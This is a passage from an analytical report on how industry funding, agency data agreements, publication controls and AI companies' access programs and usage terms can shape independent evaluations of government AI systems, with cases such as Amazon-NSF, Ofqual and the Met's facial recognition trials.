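Choices about study design and reporting can favor a company more subtly. Researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner, accepted a fairly weak standard of statistical evidence (p < 0.1) in a study of the platform's benefits for well-being. In joint studies of the 2020 US election that looked for possible harms, Meta and academic researchers used a stricter standard that corrected for the number of tests. One of these studies found 2.6% fewer votes for Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the study reported no significant effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the same result would have counted as an effect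 under the weaker standard. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice and each choice is defensible by itself, but it is worrying that the standard was looser when the finding would please the company.

Non-publication is the hardest of these to study. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its virtual reality products. Meta said that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also observe that Facebook employees published a study of a successful measure against hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no study the company has published of a measure that failed. The company has probably tried measures that failed. An agency that buys AI based on a supplier's published tests has the same problem, because it cannot tell how many other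 tests the supplier ran.

The 2025 paper bases its argument on examples, most of them about social media, that naturally look bad for companies. It is good evidence that these things happen in technology research, but it is little help in estimating how often.

### Counting company ties in AI research

Several studies have counted ties between companies and AI researchers, with very different results, mainly because they define a tie differently.

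The best-known count of professors with company funding is now several years old. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) used the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding could be determined, 77 (52%) had at some point received money directly from one of 14 large technology companies. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had received such money. Including graduate funding and past jobs raised the figure for ethics researchers to 32 of 33 (97%).

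The 97% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it would include a professor whose only tie was a summer internship at IBM decades ago, and it leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose histories were unclear. If none of those 16 had any tie, the figure would be 65%. The four universities are among the richest and most famous in the field, so the results may not apply to other universities.

Bosten and Kleinberg used a narrower definition in their study of language research. They searched the affiliations printed on each paper for company names and for abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH". This method misses professors who take company money but list only their university. The share of papers with a company author stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. It was highest at EMNLP, a leading conference (35%), and lowest at workshops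 (18%). About nine in ten papers with a company author also had an author from a university or another noncommercial body.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, checked the acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that the share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and nonprofit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. These are minimum figures, since authors do not always acknowledge their funders.

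*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest definition of an industry tie, though it covers social media research rather than AI. It counts a tie if any author had worked for, taken money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the three to five years covered by the journal's disclosure rules. Of 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, 49% had such a tie, but only 20% disclosed one.

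| Study | What counts as a tie | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | The paper acknowledges company funding | 10% of papers at leading AI conferences, 2018–2022 |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | An author lists a company affiliation | 28% of language research papers, 2000–2024 |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) | An author recently had a job with, money from or a joint paper with one of four companies | 49% of prominent social media papers |
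| Abdalla and Abdalla | A professor has ever received direct company funding | 52% of computer science professors with known funding |

None of these figures shows that the money changed a result. The 2026 study comes closest because it also compared topics. Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. This pattern is consistent with companies steering attention toward users, but it could also arise because people who study platform dynamics need less help from companies.

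In the same study, only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a company tie, and the most heavily supported tenth accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. A government looking for an independent expert can therefore usually find one easily. But authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie, so an agency that invites the most prominent experts will probably get people with company connections.

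### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with tobacco companies. In 1954, after research had linked smoking to lung cancer, the tobacco industry ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with health researchers. It also set up a research council, which by 1986 boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this research was good, but most of it was not about the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive.

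Some of this carries over to AI. Technology companies also began to fund research on the ethics of their products as public opinion turned against them and regulation became more likely. Funding influences research topics in the same way whatever the product is. Google itself used this argument when it questioned critical research by the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit funded by Oracle, another technology company.

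Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their motives. Nothing equivalent has happened for AI, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to distort research. They also concede that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that harm from an algorithm is harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking.

Another difference is that AI companies want to find some of the flaws in their products. Amazon loses customers if its speech recognition fails for people with certain accents, and it can fix the problem once it knows about it, whereas a tobacco company could not make cigarettes safe. This is a good reason to expect honest company-funded research on flaws that engineers can repair, but a weaker reason to expect it on whether an agency should use the product at all.

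AI may be worse than tobacco in one respect, because researchers often cannot examine an AI system without its owner's permission. They did not need a cigarette company's permission to study smokers.

Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they chose the comparison partly because tobacco money provokes a "negative gut reaction". That may be effective, but it is also a reason to rely on the medical evidence, which does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

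### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation's fairness program is a good test case because it had serious protections against company influence. In 2019 the foundation and Amazon each committed $10 million to research on fairness in AI. The program funded 21 projects in its first two years, according to Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*, and 13 more in its last round, according to Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon*. Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) reports that some second-round projects dealt with criminal justice and human services. Todd Leen, who helped direct the program, said in *AI Needs to Learn How to Play Fair* (2022) that many projects had computer scientists working with city planners, healthcare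 workers or the justice system. Amazon was therefore helping to fund people who were well placed to judge government AI.

Amazon had no part in choosing the winners. Under the terms in NSF (2019), the company could not join or observe the peer review and did not receive the proposals. It learned how many proposals came in, how many organizations sent them and how many fell into each rating category. Once the foundation had picked the winners, Amazon also got their names, email addresses, institutions and budgets so it could pay its share.

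Each winner then made a separate agreement with Amazon. The company could require reports, meetings and site visits, although the foundation told researchers not to share anything confidential. Amazon's scientists could advise a project only if the researchers agreed. Winners had to publish their results promptly, release their code under an open-source license and give both funders free use of any inventions. Later rules (NSF, 2021) allowed academics who also worked for Amazon to take part, but only if their main job was elsewhere and they took part solely in that main role.

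These protections did not satisfy everyone. Nicholas Weber, who studies research funding at the University of Washington, told the *Seattle Times* that companies in such programs were "more or less piggybacking" on the foundation's peer review. He also worried that researchers who refuse company money to avoid a conflict of interest would have to stay out of a federal program designed for their own field. Sarah Roberts of UCLA compared the arrangement to foxes guarding a hen house. In *Nature*, the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler argued that organizations working to make AI fair "must be publicly funded". But Weber's colleague Bill Howe welcomed the program as the first expressly about fairness in AI and called it "really quite huge".

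In reply to Benkler, the foundation said that such partnerships give university researchers real-world problems to study and that its rules protected the integrity of the work. Its spokesman, Robert Margetta, told the *Seattle Times* that the foundation had checked that the program gave Amazon no competitive advantage.

The rules seem strong against two kinds of sponsor influence. Amazon could not select friendly scientists, and it had no right to suppress results. The rules did less to protect the choice of research question. According to the call for proposals, the funded projects would enable "broadened acceptance of AI systems". Every project had to show "computational innovation" and be led by a computer scientist. A team that wanted to ask whether a county should use a risk score at all would have had trouble fitting that description.

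The rules also left researchers with reasons to stay on good terms with Amazon. The call for proposals directed applicants to the company's research awards, and Amazon could offer internships to their students. Under the 2019 plan, one of the two annual meetings was to be held at Amazon in Seattle. A researcher hoping for an Amazon award would have much the same reason for caution as one hoping for another federal grant.

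Weber's objection is probably the best one. The program shut out researchers who refuse company money on principle, and a government might want such people as evaluators. His objection applies even when the company behaves perfectly. No study seems to have compared the projects with purely public research, so it is unknown whether they were more favorable to AI. Such a comparison would have to account for the foundation's public list of awards, which gives only its own share of each budget, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*.

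### Company credits in the Genesis Mission

On October 8, 2026, the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies work with the Department of Energy and other agencies. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Anthropic and Google are also contributing. The total is 120 times the size of the fairness program and nearly half of what federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission.

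Constantin (2026), in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*, describes the companies as donating this money, but unlike with cash, researchers can usually spend credits only on the donor's own products. A lab that builds its methods around one company's models or chips may find it expensive to switch when the credits run out, and will then want more from the same company.

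The fairness program kept Amazon at a distance and made contact with its scientists optional. In one $293 million Genesis funding round, by contrast, large teams needed a private-sector partner to apply, and the department encouraged small teams to find one. Wilkinson reports that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in the first 278 awards. The department still received more than 5,000 proposals, the most in its history, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*.

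The arrangement makes sense for most of these projects. Simulating fusion reactors, for example, takes a great deal of computing power. As with the department's grants, the conflict of interest is mostly the university's. If a university's physicists depended on OpenAI's credits and a state asked the university's law school to evaluate a benefits chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model, the university would have an interest in keeping the company happy.

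If each company chooses who receives its credits, it can punish a university for a critical report. The credits would then work much like the access programs that AI companies run for outside researchers. Punishing a university would be harder if the Department of Energy distributed the credits through peer review.

### What company ties contribute

Company money also benefits research. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, cite a 2005 study which found that academics with industry funding published more than others and that the money let them study more novel and interesting topics. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an Italian study in which research output rose with industry funding up to a point, after which the benefit disappeared. Companies may prefer to fund people who are already productive, so the funding may not explain all of the higher output.

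Other researchers also cite work with company ties more often. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded AI papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. The 2026 study of social media research found that papers with company ties got about twice as much attention as independent ones, and that policy documents cited them more often. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to better data, better researchers or company publicity.

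The research with the most conflicts may reach policy makers because it has better data, which benefits governments by giving them evidence about real systems that nobody else could have collected. It may also reach them because of publicity, which is unrelated to its quality. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who severely criticize company influence, do not want an absolute barrier between universities and industry. They say collaboration gives academics data they could not get otherwise and helps their ideas reach real products and policies.

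A ban on company funding would also leave much of researchers' dependence on companies in place. Aitken and colleagues sampled 100 papers from EMNLP's 2022 conference and found that 87 used at least one pre-trained AI model, meaning one that someone else had already trained on a large body of data. Companies had produced nearly all of those models. Papers by academics alone used them as often as papers with a company author did (86% in both groups).

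## Who controls government data and the right to publish

An AI company can let a researcher test its model, but only the agency that uses the model has records of how it was used and what followed. In child welfare, for example, these records show which families a risk score flagged, what the caseworkers did and which children came to harm. A university can therefore need the agency's permission to study a government program even if it pays for the study itself. The permission usually comes with a written agreement, which may set terms for publishing the paper as well as for using the data.

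### How a data agreement can influence a study

A government agency that controls data can refuse a research request because it dislikes the question or objects to the researcher. A university team would face this risk if it requested data to study whether a county's child-neglect score improves caseworkers' decisions. In New Zealand, the police judged the sociologist Jarrod Gilbert unfit to carry out research because of "his association with gangs", according to openDemocracy's *Corporate university and its threat to academic freedom*. Gilbert studied gangs, which made contact with them hard to avoid. The police apologized after criticism in the media, but most researchers who are turned away get no media coverage.

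If the agency approves the request, it decides which fields (columns of the database) to hand over. The county could supply every score and every outcome but leave out the field that shows when a caseworker overrode the score. The team could still measure how well the score predicts harm, but not whether the score changed anyone's decision. Agencies can have legitimate privacy reasons for withholding fields, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an agency was protecting people's privacy or protecting itself.

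The team may also need permission to interview staff. If a manager chooses which caseworkers are interviewed or sits in on the interviews, those who distrust the score have a reason to keep quiet. The agency may have a right to review the paper before publication. The team will probably want next year's data, and an agency that disliked the first paper can refuse the second request, just as a funder can decline to renew a grant.

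The evidence is much better on pre-publication review than on the rest, because agencies put their review powers in writing.

### An agency that edited a paper it had not paid for

*Oversight of Research Outputs by Public Organisations* (Brandenburg and Barnett, 2025) describes an Australian state agency's review of a paper by Caitlin Brandenburg, a researcher at Bond University. The agency did not fund her study, but she needed its approval to get data and interview court staff. The agency's guidelines required pre-publication review and mentioned feedback only "vaguely", according to Times Higher Education's *Funder review rights ‘leave researchers in impossible position’* (2026).

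The feedback took more than six months to arrive and consisted of line-by-line edits that softened the wording of the results. The agency also objected to an interview quote. Times Higher Education reported that the agency wanted the researchers to replace the quote, while Future Campus' *New Rules Required to Keep Public Sector Research Public* reported that it wanted them to delete it. The two sides compromised on the text, but the agency vetoed the researchers' proposed conflict-of-interest statement, which said that the agency had reviewed and edited the paper. It also refused to discuss mediation while the university's integrity officers were present.

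The veto on disclosure seems worse than the edits, because readers had no way of knowing that the agency had edited the paper and so could not allow for it.

This is one side's account of one dispute, and because the article does not name the agency, nobody can ask for its version. But Brandenburg does not seem hostile to agencies. She told Times Higher Education that review often works well and that other agencies had not interfered significantly with her work, even on controversial topics. This paper was fairly uncontentious, and she thinks the agency simply feared it would be blamed for anything negative. An agency that edits an uncontentious paper line by line would presumably interfere at least as much with a paper reporting that its new algorithm doesn't work.

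Some government agencies treat researchers' refusal to make the agency's edits as research misconduct, but making those edits can breach Australia's national code for responsible research. The code binds academics but not public servants. Brandenburg found that outside health and the universities "there's no one responsible and no one you can complain to".

She and Adrian Barnett, of the Queensland University of Technology, then compared the research rules of several kinds of Australian public body. Future Campus reports that police and ambulance services gave themselves unrestricted powers to review and edit. Corrections agencies, which run prisons, checked for factual errors and safety risks, and Queensland's agency said its intent was "not to impose censorship or editorial changes". Education authorities generally asked only for a copy of the published paper. Brandenburg and Barnett left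 out public health services because those services do not require central review before publication.

The comparison was informal and covers what the rules allow, not what officials do. Even so, the sensitivity of the data doesn't easily explain the differences. Prisons hold information at least as dangerous in the wrong hands as an ambulance service's, yet they manage with a narrower power. The police have the broadest power and are among the agencies whose AI most needs outside evaluation.

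### Control clauses in research contracts

When an agency pays for a study, a contract usually sets out the agency's powers. A control clause lets a government decide whether, when or how research results are released. Ries and Kypri (2018), in *Government-funded Health Research Contracts in Australia*, examined contract documents for 35 projects, most of them related to health, that governments had bought from universities, research institutes and consultants. They chose tenders from government websites in 2015 without looking at the contract terms, then used freedom-of-information laws to request the final contracts. Six tenders came from the federal health department and 21 from public bodies in New South Wales, and some tenders led to contracts with several providers.

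Ries and Kypri looked for clauses on termination, intellectual property and publication in the contracts they obtained. Every contract had at least one control clause. They gave exact counts for some clauses and only "most" or "a majority" for others.

| Clause | Federal health department | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Government can end the contract without giving a reason | All draft and final contracts | All but three contracts |
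| Government owns the reports and other material | All draft contracts | A majority of drafts, rarely changed in the final contract |
| Government must approve publication | All final contracts but one | Most drafts, often softened in the final contract |

An agency can use a termination clause to stop a study when embarrassing results begin to emerge, and a new government can use one to stop a study that its predecessor ordered. Some providers negotiated an equal right to terminate, but a university that needs the money is unlikely to use it. Whoever owns a report can also decide whether anyone else sees it.

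The publication clauses varied most. One contract obliged a university to change or delete anything that the education department "reasonably believes will harm, prejudice or in any other way injure" its interests. That would surely include an accurate finding that a program had failed. Under another contract, the state health department had to approve substantial changes requested by a journal's reviewers, including any with "implications for government policy", so it could overrule the reviewers. Some contracts had no publication clause but had the same effect because they defined everything written for the project as confidential.

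Researchers sometimes negotiated the right to publish without approval. One New South Wales department hired seven research providers, six of them universities, for a common project. Its draft contract required written approval before anyone published results, but none of the seven final contracts included that clause. Ries and Kypri suspect that all the providers had objected to it. The department evidently didn't need the clause, and other agencies may be asking for a veto only because it is in their standard form.

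Ries and Kypri call this a pilot study, and 35 projects are too few to establish how common these clauses are across government. Funders may also never use the clauses, but surveys such as McCrabb and colleagues' suggest that some do intervene. In the 2006 survey of Australian public health academics, 48% of those who reported suppression said their work had drawn attention to failings in health services, the most common answer, and 26% said it had described the health of a vulnerable group. An evaluation of a benefits algorithm could easily draw attention to failings in a public service and describe how a vulnerable group is faring.

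### When review becomes censorship

Agencies have good reasons to read a paper before it comes out. A table with very small counts can identify a child. A detailed description of a fraud detector can help people evade it. Outsiders also misread databases, and an official may be the only person who knows that a field's meaning changed in 2022. Brandenburg and Barnett accept edits that protect confidentiality, security or copyright, or that add a disclaimer, none of which requires an agency to change the conclusions.

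Brandenburg and Barnett make five recommendations to keep review within these limits:

1. Set clear boundaries on the edits an agency may make.
2. Never allow an agency to suppress findings completely.
3. Set a deadline for the review.
4. Set out a clear procedure for disputes.
5. Create independent bodies to oversee research integrity.

A deadline matters because a long delay can have the same effect as a ban. Brandenburg and Barnett want agencies to finish their reviews within a month, according to Future Campus. One of the contracts in the 2018 study let the ministry reject material on reasonable grounds until 18 months after the researchers delivered their final reports. In that time, a county could renew its contract for a risk score before the evaluation was published.

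A government agency's comments are harmless, and often useful, if the researchers can ignore them. Under a contract with the New South Wales justice department, the university had to consider the department's comments but was not "obliged to follow" them. Other contracts also allowed "review and comments" but required the researchers to incorporate the feedback, which amounts to a veto.

The value of a dispute procedure depends on who decides the dispute. Under one federal contract, a university needed a health commission's approval before submitting journal articles, and if the two disagreed, an advisory group organized by the commission gave the final opinion. A panel chosen by both sides, or a national integrity office, would be more convincing.

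Universities already insist on some of these terms when the sponsor is a company. Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues (2014), in *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*, interviewed 90 companies in 2008 about their work with universities. Most American and Canadian research universities had written policies that let a sponsor delay publication only to remove its own confidential information or apply for patents, and only for a limited time, usually less than six months. The University of Toronto and its hospitals had banned clauses that let sponsors "suppress or otherwise censor research results". Canada's association of university teachers wanted a strict 60-day limit on delays.

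Practice differed in Japan, which let companies censor academic papers, and in Britain, where a set of model contracts called the Lambert Agreements let sponsors control publication if they paid the full economic cost of the project. Brandenburg's agency, by comparison, controlled the wording without paying anything.

Publication policies seem to help, but they don't end the pressure to hold back results. Kneller and colleagues cite a 2006 survey of American life scientists in which 5% of those with company funding had delayed a publication by more than six months to slow the spread of undesired results, compared with 1% of those without it. In their interviews, they also found frequent tension over publication in narrowly focused projects and little in exploratory ones. An evaluation of one agency's software is very narrowly focused, so a university should settle the publication terms before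 the work starts.

The strongest objection to demanding better terms is that the agency can refuse. Brandenburg and Barnett themselves warn that public bodies might stop allowing the research. Ries and Kypri add that governments could hire private consultants, whom they may regard as more compliant. An individual researcher who needs the data can do little about this. The seven-provider project suggests that universities are in a better position when they all refuse the same clause. A researcher is also in a better position if their government has adopted the rule for every agency.

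Ries and Kypri want governments to publish the contracts and results on a public register. If an agency withheld a report for privacy or security, the register would still have to list it and give the reason. They concede that agencies might respond by controlling the design of studies more tightly. But a register would at least let outsiders count the missing reports, which nobody can do now.

### Ofqual and the Royal Statistical Society

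In March 2020 the British government closed schools because of the coronavirus and canceled the summer's public exams. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, had to produce grades without them. It developed a statistical model that combined teachers' predictions and rankings of their students with each school's past results. The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, wrote to Ofqual in April to warn about the difficulties, according to Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row*. The society thought Ofqual's technical advisory group had too few independent members and offered two of its own fellows, who had no ties to regulators or exam boards.

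Ofqual said it could consider the prospective advisers only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Ofqual's *Non Disclosure Agreement* (2020) lasted five years and covered technical, strategic and operational information "of whatever kind" that Ofqual supplied for the project. Signatories also needed written consent to announce their involvement. The agreement did not cover information that was public or that the adviser had developed independently.

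The society questioned the terms on May 13 and received a reply 51 days later. By then it had given up waiting and sent its concerns about transparency to a parliamentary committee, and the fellows never joined.

The dispute became public in August, when the grades came out. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) wrote that the agreement would have stopped its fellows from "commenting in any way on the final choice of the model" for years. Ofqual (2020) replied that this was wrong, because the agreement protected only confidential information and anyone could comment on the model once Ofqual had published it. The society's president and vice-president accepted that signatories could discuss whatever Ofqual chose to publish, but objected to the restriction on what it did not publish (Ashby and Witherspoon, 2020). For example, an adviser who learned in a meeting who had set the limit on grade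 inflation, and why, could not have revealed it for five years if Ofqual left it out.

The agreement supports the society on this narrower point. The society's first letter probably overstated the ban, and Ofqual was right that advisers need to speak freely while a model is unfinished. But the society had already accepted that its fellows should not give a running commentary or reveal data about schools. It wanted them to be free to explain the decisions afterward, and five years is a long time to wait for that when students need their grades in the same month.

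All four UK nations had used a model of this general kind, and after a public outcry all four went back to the grades schools had submitted. Humpherson (2020), in *Ed Humpherson to RSS*, agreed to the society's request for a review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics. The office's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that the teams had acted with integrity under severe time pressure. It also found "limited professional statistical consensus" on the method and said that broader technical challenge might have helped.

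That gives the society some support, but it doesn't prove that two more statisticians would have prevented the grading failure. The models also failed in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, where Ofqual's confidentiality agreement did not apply. The society kept its freedom to criticize by refusing to sign, and used that freedom to win an official review. But refusing also meant that its fellows had no privileged access to the data or the discussions while the model could still have been changed.

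### Essex and the London police

By contrast, London's Metropolitan Police let two University of Essex academics, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, watch six of its ten trials of live facial recognition, a system that compares the faces of passersby with a watchlist of wanted people. In a highly critical report published in July 2019, they said they could confirm only eight of the system's 42 matches in those six trials as correct. They also thought a court might well find the trials unlawful.

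The police called the report negative and unbalanced, and they preferred their own measure, which put the error rate at about one in 1,000. Both figures can be correct because the police's figure is a share of faces scanned and the report's is a share of alerts. If the cameras scan 10,000 faces and raise 15 alerts, ten of them false, the system is wrong about 0.1% of the faces but about two-thirds of the alerts. The first figure matters to a commander deciding how many officers to send, and the second to a person stopped by those officers. An agency with the power to edit the report could have insisted on the first figure alone without publishing a false number.

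The case is moderate evidence that researchers can have close access and still publish criticism. The researchers saw the system in use, reached a conclusion that their host disliked and published it. The report did not stop the police from adopting the technology. They announced in January 2020 that they would begin using it operationally, and in October 2026 the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page still listed real-time searches for people on a watchlist as a typical use. The 2019 figures are weak evidence of how accurate today's software is. Freedom to publish gave the public and the courts better information, but the police still decided whether to use the technology.

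### Taking the decision away from the agency

Researchers would have less reason to please an agency if someone else decided who could use its data. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 partly achieves this. It lets public bodies share de-identified data (records without names or other direct identifiers) with accredited researchers. The UK Statistics Authority, which is independent of the departments that supply the data, accredits the researchers, their projects and the secure facilities where they work. Researchers analyze the data inside the facility, and staff check that what they take out does not identify anyone. The staff's own program is not under study, so they have no particular reason to soften the conclusions. The authority also publishes a register of accredited projects, so outsiders can notice if a study never appears.

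Ofqual's grading data became an early test. In the same August 2020 letter that defended the confidentiality agreement, Ofqual said it was exploring how to release the full dataset so that others could see how different approaches would have worked. The result was GRADE, which Ofqual's *Grading and Admissions Data for England (GRADE) framework* describes as a joint project with the Department for Education and UCAS, the university admissions service. The UK Statistics Authority's *Adding value by making linked data on grades and university admissions* says one of the project's aims was to learn lessons from the 2020 grades. The data now run from 2017 to 2024, according to ADR UK's *Grading and Admissions Data for England*, so an accredited statistician can compare the year of the algorithm with the years before and after.

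This is a real gain over the terms the society turned down, because a critic can now test a rival model without joining an advisory group or promising Ofqual five years of silence. But the data arrived after the government had abandoned the algorithm, too late for a bad evaluation to discredit a program still in use. Grades and admissions records also can't show who chose the limit on grade inflation, which is what the society wanted its fellows to be free to discuss.

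The act's larger weakness is that it permits agencies to share data but does not oblige them to. The agency still decides whether to supply a dataset and which fields to include, and for some datasets it must also approve each project. This part of the act does not cover bodies that provide health services. Accredited access therefore reduces the agency's influence over the paper more than its influence over the research question, and does very little about data the agency never supplies. A law could close part of that gap by requiring any agency that uses a high-stakes algorithm to deposit the scores, overrides and outcomes.

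No study seems to have compared the findings of accredited researchers with those of researchers who negotiated directly with an agency, so there is no direct evidence that the system makes evaluations more critical or more accurate. The system also suits some AI programs better than others. Deposited records would probably be enough to test whether a child-neglect score predicts harm, but Fussey and Murray had to be present to see what officers did when the software raised an alert.

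## When AI companies decide which academics may study their models

An agency can open its records to an evaluator and still be unable to authorize every test, because the AI model it uses may belong to a company. Suppose a state answers questions about unemployment benefits with a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. The state controls the chatbot's instructions, the documents it draws on and the logs of its answers. OpenAI controls the model and sets rules for everyone who uses it, including the state and any professor the state asks to evaluate the chatbot.

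The rules allow many useful tests. A professor could put 500 benefits questions to the chatbot, have caseworkers grade the answers and publish the error rate without asking OpenAI for anything. But to find out whether a desperate applicant could push the chatbot into giving dangerous advice, she would have to try to defeat the model's safeguards. OpenAI's terms for US federal buyers, which the government's purchasing agency approved on April 30, 2026, forbid customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A customer that breaks this rule also loses the contract's protection against claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also bans jailbreaking (tricking a model into producing harmful material) "without prior authorization from Anthropic".

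Under the federal terms, OpenAI can suspend an agency's service only if the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency. OpenAI's ordinary business terms in May 2025 also let it suspend customers who broke its policies, so a county that bought on those terms had less protection. The difference suggests that a large buyer can get better terms. A government could presumably also ask for a clause that lets its evaluators test the safeguards.

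The professor could instead test the public version of the model on her own account. But she would not have the state's instructions and documents, so the model might answer her differently than it answers applicants.

### What the access programs offer

In an access program, an AI company gives outside researchers credits (prepaid use of a model), models or data on terms the company sets. Anyone can buy access to the public models at the normal price, so for a small study a program is only a discount, but a study that sends a model hundreds of thousands of questions may depend on one.

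OpenAI's Researcher Access Program is probably the most useful to critics, because it invites work on fairness, misuse and AI's effects on society. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI checks whether each proposal fits the program's priorities, and researchers who need more credits have to apply again and describe their progress. Anthropic has an External Researcher Access Program for work on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* lists evaluations and benchmarks among the subjects that most interest the company.

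The newest offers are mostly for scientists who use AI as a tool. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which took applications on November 23, 2026, is open to seven fields, including biology, physics and computer science, but not to law, social science or public policy. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) is for the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering and related fields. Anthropic's AI for Science gives credits for research projects, and *Expanding support for scientists* announced in August 2026 that a project could now get up to $50,000. A computer scientist who audits a benefits chatbot might qualify for some of this support, but a law professor doing the same audit would probably have to pay.

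| Program | What researchers get | How the company selects them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months | Quarterly review against its research priorities |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Three free seats for up to 12 months | Application from a listed field, with recent publications |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Monthly review of merit, impact, feasibility and biosecurity |
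| Claude Team plan for scientists | Free standard seats for 12 months, up to 25 per lab | Anthropic decides eligibility "in its sole discretion" |
| Google Gemini Academic Program | Credits and higher usage limits | Monthly review |

Researchers in these programs must follow much the same rules as other customers. Anthropic tells applicants to AI for Science that it will not exempt them from its usage policy, even for red-teaming, and that it will act when an organization's prompts reach its thresholds for violations. OpenAI invites research on how people could misuse its models but holds researchers to its usage policies. A researcher who thinks OpenAI has suspended her by mistake can appeal through the company's help center. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also forbid customers to reverse engineer its services or use them to build competing products.

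The OpenAI and Anthropic credit programs cover only public models. Anthropic reserves its unreleased models for what it calls "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to new models. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) restricted their use of the models to safety research and allowed the company to read their prompts and withdraw any feature without notice.

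The companies' published terms are better on publication rights than many of the government contracts that Ries and Kypri examined. None of the three companies' program terms include a right to approve papers. OpenAI says in its *Sharing & publication policy* that it welcomes research on its models, including their weaknesses and biases, and that it "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users" when a publication deals with security or misuse.

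Access usually ends because the credits or the free year run out. Google also states that it will grant and remove credits "at Google's discretion". Anthropic can close its offer of free seats at any time, but labs that already have them normally keep them free for the rest of their 12 months. This protects a lab that publishes something critical in its third month, but only for that year.

### What the companies leave unstated

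In their program terms, none of the three companies threatens to count a critical paper against a researcher's next application, but none promises not to. Google does not explain what would lead it to remove someone's credits, OpenAI does not define "appropriate actions", and Anthropic does not give the violation rates at which it acts. Anthropic also says it cannot reply individually to unsuccessful applicants to AI for Science, so a critic it rejected would not learn why.

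The public program terms do not include the numbers of applicants and refusals, which outsiders would need to check whether critics are refused more often. They also do not cover the separate agreements for testing unreleased models, so an applicant cannot tell from the terms what testers of those models may publish. These agreements matter most to anyone who wants to find problems before an agency starts using a model.

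### How future access can bias a report

Kirkham (2022) argues in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* that the mere possibility of a company withdrawing its support has a chilling effect on researchers. A small model shows when this possibility would give a researcher reason to soften a report.

Suppose a year's access to a company's model is worth V to an academic, counting the papers and grants it makes possible. She values later years less, so each year of waiting multiplies that value by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1. Access from next year onward is then worth dV + d²V + d³V + …, which adds up to dV/(1−d). Let p be the chance that honest criticism ends her access. If softening her report removes that risk, it saves her p × dV/(1−d) on average.

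Softening also has a cost. Let q be the chance that someone exposes it, and L the loss to her reputation if they do. Softening pays when

p × dV/(1−d) > qL

With the invented values V = 10, d = 0.8, q = 0.1 and L = 50, future access is worth 40 and the expected loss from exposure is 5. Softening saves 12 if p is 0.3, for a net gain of 7, but only 2 if p is 0.05, for a net loss of 3. The expected gain and loss are equal when p is 0.125, or one chance in eight.

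Whether researchers soften a report depends on their own estimate of p, the chance that the company would punish them for criticism. If they put it above one in eight, they could still soften their reports even if the company would never punish a critic. Researchers have to guess at p when a company keeps its discretion over access and doesn't publish its refusals. A promise to renew access regardless of findings would lower their estimate, if they believed it.

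Changing the other terms could also remove the incentive to soften. If giving a second team the same data raised q to 0.3, the expected loss from exposure would be 15, and softening would not be worthwhile even with p at 0.3. If public money replaced most of what the company provides and V fell to 4, softening would save only 4.8, slightly too little to be worthwhile.

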